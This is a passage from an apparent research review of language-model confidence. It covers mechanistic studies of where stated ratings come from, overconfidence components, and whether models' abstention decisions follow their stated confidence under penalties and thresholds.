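Kumaran and colleagues infer that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The rating clearly reflects something other than token probabilities, but that does not make it more accurate. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the stated ratings. The variance that token probabilities don't explain could come from a real check of the answer, from the familiarity of the topic, or from habits unrelated to correctness. Patching can't distinguish these sources because it contrasts an intact answer with a meaningless average, and that difference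 is much easier to detect than the one between California and Georgia.

Probes could decode both correctness and the upcoming rating from activations at the token after the line break, but changing those activations did not affect the rating. Interventions are therefore necessary to trace where the rating comes from.

### Replications and partial effects

The main pattern, with effects at the line break and none at the next token, also appeared in Gemma with a 0–100 scale, in Gemma on mathematics problems, and in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, patching worked, but the swaps produced only a statistically insignificant trend. Gemma rated most of those answers highly, which left few low-confidence cases.

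Results were mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping worked at the line break after its answer, but replacing the line break's activations with an average had no effect. Probes showed that information about the rating built up over the written reasoning and peaked at its last token. At the final colon, the model could presumably use the information from there, so it did not need the line break. This fits the finding that editing a model's reasoning changes its ratings (see the section on reasoning before the rating).

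Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether small changes in prompt wording alter the stored signal or only how the model turns it into a rating. This gap matters for prompting because, if a request to be cautious changes only that last step, the stored signal would be a more stable measure of confidence than anything the model writes.

### Components that raise the rating

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of high ratings on wrong answers. They tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, Natural Questions and MMLU. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered wrongly.

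They then replaced the wrong answer with the correct one and had the model rate that instead. In the peach example, a model that had answered "Georgia" would now rate "California". They measured the effect with a continuous score based on the difference between the network's output values for high and low ratings, which can change even if the written rating does not. They searched for the mechanism only in cases where the correct answer scored lower than the model's own wrong answer by at least a set amount.

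Their next step was to find the connections in the network that accounted for the drop. They ran the model on both versions of the prompt and gave each connection a score:

contribution = (activation with the wrong answer − activation with the truth) × average effect of that activation on the confidence score

The method averages the effect over a series of steps between the two versions. For example, if a connection's activation differs by 0.5 and each unit of activation raises the confidence score by 2, the connection contributes 1.

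The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and acted at the last token of the prompt. Removing the identified components eliminated 74% to 79% of the confidence signal. The components were largely the same across different sets of questions. In the larger Qwen2.5 7B, nine of the ten most important components were the same for PopQA and Natural Questions, and most were in the last ten of the model's 28 layers.

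When Zhao and colleagues inserted a different wrong answer instead of the correct one, the score fell by about as much. These components therefore respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. Zhao and colleagues see them as a mechanism that inflates confidence, but they may accurately reflect the model's strong preference for its own answer. That preference would look like inflation in a study of wrong answers, even though it would seem well-founded if the answers were right.

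A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented identical answers either as the model's own reply or as text from the user. Six open models gave up to 26% higher confidence to the answers presented as their own.

In other cases, inserting the truth raised the confidence score. Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on these for comparison, and in Qwen none of the ten most important components matched those from the main analysis. They take this as a sign that the main mechanism is specific to overconfidence. It also suggests that the model can raise the rating by another route when the answer is right.

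They also compared the confidence components with those that help Qwen retrieve the answer to a PopQA question. Their reported overlap corresponds to three shared components among the ten most important in each set. They conclude that stated confidence is poorly aligned with the model's factual knowledge. That may be true, but one search traced an answer and the other a rating, and the late layers would have to treat these outputs differently even in a model whose ratings were perfectly faithful.

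### Whether the correction leaves useful ratings

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the ratings. They either replaced the output of the main components with an average over many cases, or subtracted part of the difference between the wrong-answer and correct-answer versions. The second is a form of steering. Their calibration errors (ECE) appear below with those from Platt scaling, which leaves the model alone and fits a simple curve that converts its ratings into probabilities:

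| Model and questions | Original ratings | Components averaged | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Natural Questions | 0.555 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

The most striking result is Llama's ECE of 0.018 on PopQA after averaging. The Brier score for these ratings was 0.161. A constant rating equal to the model's accuracy would score accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so the result looks quite different depending on how many questions Llama answered correctly:

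| Llama's accuracy on PopQA | Brier score of a constant rating | Advantage of the corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.160 | none |
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.027 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.049 |

The figures from Xia and colleagues in an earlier section implied an average accuracy of about 32% on PopQA for 11 models, all at least twice as large as Llama 3.2 3B. An accuracy near 20% is therefore plausible for the smaller model. If so, the correction would have reduced the ratings to little more than the model's average score.

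Steering at a strength of 0.5 had a better Brier score on the same questions, 0.146. The averaged ratings had an ECE of only 0.018, which is too little calibration error to explain the difference, so averaging must have discarded information that steering kept. This loss is expected because averaging gives the main components the same output for every question.

The intervention lowered confidence, as expected if these components raise it, but the MMLU ratings remained nearly useless for deciding which answers to trust. This holds whatever the models' accuracy, because giving every answer a rating equal to the model's accuracy yields a Brier score no worse than 0.25. Llama's best score after the correction was 0.242, at most 0.008 better than that constant rating. Qwen's was 0.263, worse than rating every answer at 0.5.

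Platt scaling also had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons, although it requires a set of answers marked correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues present their corrections mainly as causal evidence about the components, which is a better use for them than calibration.

### Ratings that hardly depend on the answer

A rating could also be high because the model barely takes its answer into account. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected up to 30 different answers to each TriviaQA question, and used the listed options for MMLU and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. For each answer, they recorded the probability of every possible rating.

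To compare the ratings of two answers, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *P* and *Q* as the two distributions of ratings and *M* as their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Yang and colleagues also used. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no rating in common. Suppose a model rates "California" at 9 with a probability of 90% and at 8 otherwise, and rates "Georgia" at 9 with a probability of 70% and at 8 otherwise. The divergence is about 0.03.

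Most of the divergences were close to zero, though some pairs of answers differed much more. Seo, Lim and Kim count two distributions as similar if the divergence is at most 0.1. This limit is generous, because the probability of a 9 could fall from 90% to 51% without the divergence exceeding it. The concentration near zero is therefore better evidence of similarity than the share of pairs under the limit.

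They also replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens. In the examples they show, from Llama on TriviaQA and Mistral 7B on LogiQA, the ratings stayed high even though there was no answer left to rate.

Ratings that don't depend on the answer can still reflect how easy the question looks, but in these models they hardly did. Across three models and three sets of questions, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56. Explicitly telling the models to consider their own answers changed it by at most 0.035, so this prompt could not bring out any information the models had about their answers.

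Training worked better. The researchers took TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly and added a wrong answer from its other samples. One pair had Nevada and California as answers to which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing licence in 1998. They trained the model to give different ratings to the two answers, with the right one higher and the two averages adding up to 1. One to two thousand such examples were enough to change the AUROC as follows:

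| Model | TriviaQA, before and after | MMLU, before and after | LogiQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.58 |

After training, the ratings fell when padding replaced the answer. Seo, Lim and Kim conclude that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. The gains on MMLU and LogiQA, which were not part of the training, suggest that the models already had useful information that their ratings had not reflected.

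That information may be the model's preference among answers, as in Yax and colleagues' study, rather than knowledge of which one is true. In every training pair, the model produced the right answer by choosing the most probable token at each step and the wrong answer by random sampling. A model could therefore meet the training objective by giving high ratings to the answers it favours.

The training also lowers ratings in general, because it makes the ratings of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1. On SciQ, where the models answered more than 90% of questions correctly overall, Gemma's ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.142.

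### Whether the three accounts can hold together

A model could have both a stored evaluation and a mechanism that inflates ratings, and the two may work one after the other. In Gemma, the confidence signal reached the final colon about halfway through the network. In Qwen2.5 7B, the components Zhao and colleagues identified were mostly past the halfway point, so they could raise a rating after the stored signal had arrived. Both groups found their effects in this Qwen model, but nobody has looked for both in the same experiment.

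Such a combination could also make the rating look detached from the answer. Suppose the model has an internal estimate of 0.9 for "California" and 0.5 for "Georgia", and the late layers turn it into

rating = 0.8 + 0.2 × estimate

The ratings would be 0.98 and 0.90. On a letter scale from A to E, both would probably become an A, so a user would not see that the model had evaluated the two answers quite differently.

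Zhao and colleagues cite the *ADVICE* results in support of their own, but inflated confidence can still depend on the answer even if it doesn't track correctness. Their confidence score did change when they replaced the model's answer, although they had selected cases where this happened. These cases may resemble the minority in which Seo, Lim and Kim found large differences between answers.

Results conflict on whether a model evaluates its answer when rating its confidence or ignores it. Corrupting the answer reduced Gemma 3 27B's high ratings to the lowest class, whereas Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B kept giving high ratings when padding replaced the answer. Both claims can't be true of the same model under the same prompt, but these experiments differed in several ways.

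Size may be one reason, since Gemma 3 27B is about three times as large as the models in *ADVICE* and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better. But size can't explain everything, because the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, had an ECE of 0.06 in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments with TriviaQA and ten phrases, and 0.65 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with PopQA. PopQA is harder, and the requests for a rating also differed.

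The position of the answer is another likely reason. In *ADVICE*, the request for a rating comes before the answer, and the model writes the answer and the rating in a single reply. Kumaran and colleagues put the answer in the prompt and the request after it. If models are more confident in answers that appear in their own replies, the *ADVICE* arrangement would encourage uniformly high ratings, while Kumaran and colleagues' arrangement would encourage the model to treat the answer as something to check.

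The stored signal may also be a coarse check of whether the text looks like a reasonable answer. Such a check would respond strongly to an absurd answer but barely distinguish between two plausible ones. Kim and Kang found this pattern when they supplied the answers themselves.

Kumaran and colleagues moved activations between different questions, so their swaps can't settle this. Their high-confidence cases may have had more familiar subjects as well as better answers. Swapping activations between "California" and "Georgia" as answers to the same question would remove the difference in subject. If the rating still followed the activations, the line break would hold an evaluation of the particular answer. Otherwise, the stored signal would mostly reflect the question.

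## Whether models act on the confidence they state

Researchers can also test a model's stated confidence without examining its internals, by giving it a decision that should depend on how sure it is. If the model states 60% confidence but acts as if it were certain, its stated confidence and its behaviour can't both reflect the same belief.

Choices are useful evidence because a model can state a probability without acting on it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it explains a model's decisions. The decisions should shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises, and the probability should reflect everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 40 of them.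 If those 40 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 60, the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities left out.

A model that halved every probability before reporting it would still meet both conditions, because Yamin and colleagues make no assumption about how much weight the model gives each kind of error. To test whether the reported probabilities are too high or too low, researchers have to set the penalty for each kind of error themselves.

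### Keeping an answer when asked to reconsider

An earlier test attached no cost to errors. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, assumed that a confident model would keep its answer when told to think again and a doubtful one would change it. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, and Mistral Large 2. On 187 yes-or-no questions about causes, the models changed this share of their answers:

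| Request to reconsider | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please think again carefully" | 17% | 61% | 87% |
| The same, with a note that double-checking is routine | 4% | 50% | 71% |
| The same note, after the model has stated its confidence | 2% | 33% | 1% |

Stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether a model would change its answer when told to think again. On 250 questions about whether an argument was valid, GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence of 100 out of 100. But when told to think again in a separate conversation, it changed 88% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%.

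On the questions about causes, the models kept answers more often if they had rated them at 95 or above. GPT-4o kept 93% of those answers and 77% of the others. GPT-4-turbo kept 42% and 27%, and Mistral kept 16% and 0%, but the differences for these two models may be due to chance.

Pawitan and Holmes also asked for fair betting odds. GPT-4o gave even odds, which imply a 50% chance of being right, on 55% of the questions about causes. When the request was shorter, it gave even odds 81% of the time, and then kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes suspect the model misunderstood the question.

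Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models had no "internally coherent sense of confidence". But they acknowledge that a request to think again may suggest that the answer was wrong, so a model trained to be agreeable might change its answer without doubting it. The drop in the first two rows of the table fits this explanation.

Mistral's drop from 71% to 1% may have occurred simply because the model stayed consistent with the high score it had already written, which was part of the text it was continuing. Agreement between a rating and a choice in the same conversation is therefore weak evidence that both come from one internal estimate. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

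### The rule for answering or abstaining

A penalty for wrong answers determines which choice fits a given rating. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and abstention (declining to answer) scores 0. If the chance of being right is *c*, the average score for answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

This is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

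At λ = 10 the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model that is 85% sure should therefore abstain, because answering would score 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 on average. The same model should answer when the penalty is smaller:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for answering when 85% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.65 |
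| 100 | 0.99 | −14.15 |

At λ = 100, the threshold for answering is slightly above 0.99, so a model should abstain even when it states 99% confidence. A model that states its confidence in multiples of five should answer only when it states 100%.

### Penalties that hardly change behaviour

Wang, Zhou and colleagues built a test called RiskEval around this rule in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They tested ten models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The questions were 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 school maths problems from GSM8K, and all of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The prompt gave the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked for either an answer with a numerical confidence or the word "ABSTAIN".

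As the penalty rose, the models abstained on almost the same share of questions. Their stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, because a penalty affects whether a model should answer but not how likely it is to be right. Telling the models to use this confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, replacing each model's decision with the one that its stated confidence implied. They divided the scores by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold, so one that gets 40% right at λ = 10 scores 0.40 − 0.91 = −0.51. For penalties of 10 or more, the average scores for four of the models were:

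| Model and questions | Model's own decisions | Rule applied to its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPQA | −0.181 | 0.007 |
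| Gemini 3 Flash, GSM8K | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5 mini, GSM8K | 0.003 | 0.022 |

Wang and colleagues argue that these gains confirm that the ratings are often useful but the models fail to use them. The large gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence for this, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0, better than any of the ten models did even with the rule. GPT-5 nano gained the most there because its average rating was only 0.51, so the rule made it abstain almost every time. The smaller gains on GSM8K are better evidence that the ratings are useful. With the rule, Gemini scored 0.030, which is higher than it scored with its own decisions and higher than it would have scored by always abstaining, so its ratings must have helped identify wrong answers.

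The models' decisions mostly agreed with the rule at penalties up to 5, but agreement dropped sharply at penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into "unstable behavior". But between those penalties the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.91, past some of the ratings that models use most, so a model whose behavior did not change would show the same drop.

The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. It included the instruction to "provide your best answer", which remained in the version that told models to use their confidence. It also asked for the answer before the rating, so a model that doesn't reason first would have to answer without the rating that was supposed to guide its decision whether to answer. Asking for the rating first would be a fairer test of whether models can use it.

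Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal estimate may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does, in which case the stated confidence would be misleading. But for this to explain a model that answered nearly everything on Humanity's Last Exam at λ = 100, its internal estimate would have to be about 99% for answers that were mostly wrong.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

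Kumaran, who also led the study of the line break in the previous section, reached a more positive conclusion with another group. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 short factual questions into four-option multiple choice and ran an experiment in four phases:

| Phase | What the model had to do | What the researchers wanted to learn |
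|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four options | Its confidence when it could not abstain |
| 2 | Answer the same questions, with a fifth option for abstaining | Whether it abstained where its earlier confidence was low |
| 3 | Repeat phase 2 on 500 questions while the researchers steered its activations | Whether changing the activations changed abstention |
| 4 | Abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold | Whether it followed the threshold |

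The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. Phase 3, which requires access to activations, used only Gemma. The researchers measured token confidence from the probabilities of the option numbers, rescaled to match accuracy. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its answer and had it choose one of ten confidence phrases.

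In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and token confidence from phase 1 best predicted whether it would abstain. The standardised effect of token confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of question difficulty, question wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Token confidence alone left much of the model's behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (0 means no predictive value and 1 means a perfect fit).

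GPT-4o's abstentions removed right answers as well as wrong ones. Between phase 1 and phase 2, the share of questions it got wrong fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, and the share it got right fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered in phase 2 was therefore 69.1%, only a little higher than in phase 1. If it did equally well on those questions in both phases, it must have answered correctly in phase 1 about 60% of the questions it later declined. A model can act on its confidence and still gain little accuracy on the questions it answers if its confidence only weakly predicts whether it is right.

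The phase 2 prompt makes the abstentions harder to interpret. It warned that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model could abstain because it judged all four answers to be wrong rather than because it was unsure which one was right. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so their finding that confidence predicted abstention in all the models covers only models that abstained fairly often under this prompt.

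### Steering abstention

In phase 3, the researchers added a vector to Gemma's activations, as in the steering experiments of the previous section. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate from about 28% to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The accuracy of the answers Gemma gave changed much less, from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

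Kumaran and colleagues take this as direct evidence that confidence causes abstention. But the cases they used to make the vector differed in how much more confident the model was in its best answer than in the abstention option. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the high-confidence cases and 0.27 in the low-confidence ones. The vector may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose the abstention option. If so, adding it would change how often Gemma abstains, whether or not it changed Gemma's confidence in the answer.

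The researchers also estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the answers and the abstention option. This figure doesn't resolve the problem, because Gemma abstains whenever the abstention option is more probable than the other four, so the shift is just a finer measurement of the choice it is supposed to explain. A vector built from phase 1, when the model couldn't abstain, would provide a cleaner test.

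### What stated confidence adds

The result that bears most directly on stated confidence comes from phases 1 and 2. Kumaran and colleagues predicted each model's abstentions from its token confidence and features of the question, then added its stated confidence:

| Model | AUROC for correctness, stated | AUROC for correctness, token | Fit without stated confidence (pseudo-R²) | Fit with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
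| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped to predict when each model would abstain. The ratings and the abstentions came from separate conversations, so the model can't have been trying to stay consistent with a rating it had already given. This is good evidence that a rating can reflect something that also affects the model's choices, even when it is a poor guide to correctness. It doesn't show that the rating, or the state behind it, causes the abstention, because how plausible or familiar an answer looks could affect both.

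Neither score captures everything relevant to the decision whether to abstain. Even after the researchers accounted for both scores, Gemma's activations just before its phase 1 answer still predicted its later abstentions, with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers do not know what this extra information is. It does not seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a probe trained to detect correctness added nothing to the prediction.

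### Following a stated threshold

The phase 4 prompt told the models to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer only if the estimate was above a given threshold. It did not suggest that a question might have no right option. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose and on questions where their phase 1 confidence was low. For GPT-4o, the threshold and token confidence had similar standardised effects on abstention (1.03 and 1.09).

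The models did not follow the thresholds exactly. A model that is 80% confident in an answer should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. In the fitted results, GPT-4o at that confidence was already equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%. Gemma reached this point at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. These gaps depend on the researchers' rescaled token confidence, which may differ from the silent estimate the prompt requested.

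Gemma's behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. A model may appear unable to follow a confidence threshold only because the wording doesn't suit it.

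### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested whether a model abstains on the questions where its confidence is lowest, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it abstains more often when the penalty for errors is larger. A model that always declined the 10% of questions it was least confident about, whatever the penalty, would do well on the first test and fail the second.

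The instructions also differed. In phase 4, the model received the threshold as a percentage and only had to compare it with its confidence. In RiskEval, it had to calculate the threshold from the penalty (for example, 91% for a penalty of 10). The phase 2 prompt gave no number but encouraged caution, whereas RiskEval's prompt called for a best answer.

The format of the questions may matter too. When abstention is one of five numbered options, choosing it is as easy as choosing an answer, and the model's probabilities for all five are directly comparable, whereas on an open question the model has to write "ABSTAIN". But format can't be the whole explanation, because RiskEval also found no adjustment to penalties on GPQA, which is multiple choice. The studies also used different models, and the Llama model that Kumaran and colleagues excluded would have looked more like those in RiskEval.

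Models can also abstain too often under a penalty. In Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass format, small Qwen models often passed on questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving one model the same questions with either a penalty or the equivalent confidence threshold. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) already includes multiple-choice prompts with penalties, such as one point for a right answer and minus eight for a wrong one. The matching prompt would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above 89%.

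### The same decision in three forms

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for decisions about uncertain events. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each prompt expressed the threshold for acting in one of three equivalent ways. For example, it told the model to act if the probability was above 33%, described a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one otherwise.

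Weaker models behaved differently depending on the form of the instructions, and often required a higher probability before acting on a bet. This supports the idea that converting costs into a threshold is a separate difficulty. The effect was largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, which also came closest to the thresholds in the instructions.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's belief, could predict the model's responses to 16 different prompts. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. One stated probability predicted responses more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the other responses. For weak models, a single number summarized the responses much less well.

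Yamin and colleagues' results from four medical tasks also suggest that stated probabilities are useful but incomplete. They measured how much knowing the model's decision, in addition to its stated probability, improved their predictions of a patient's true condition. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. Rounding could account for some of this improvement. If a model's estimates for two patients are 58% and 62% but it writes 60% for both, its decisions can still reflect the difference.

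Asking for a rating and a decision in separate conversations may widen the gap between them. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A rating and a decision from different conversations can therefore disagree because the model reached different conclusions, even if each is consistent with the reasoning that led to it.

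Smolin and Wilder's encouraging results do not contradict RiskEval. The thresholds in their study ran only from 5% to 33%, equivalent to RiskEval penalties of about 0.05 to 0.5, which are far below the levels at which the rule calls for widespread abstention. The probabilities in their study also concerned outside events, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. A model could use those probabilities consistently and still be poor at judging which of its own answers are wrong.
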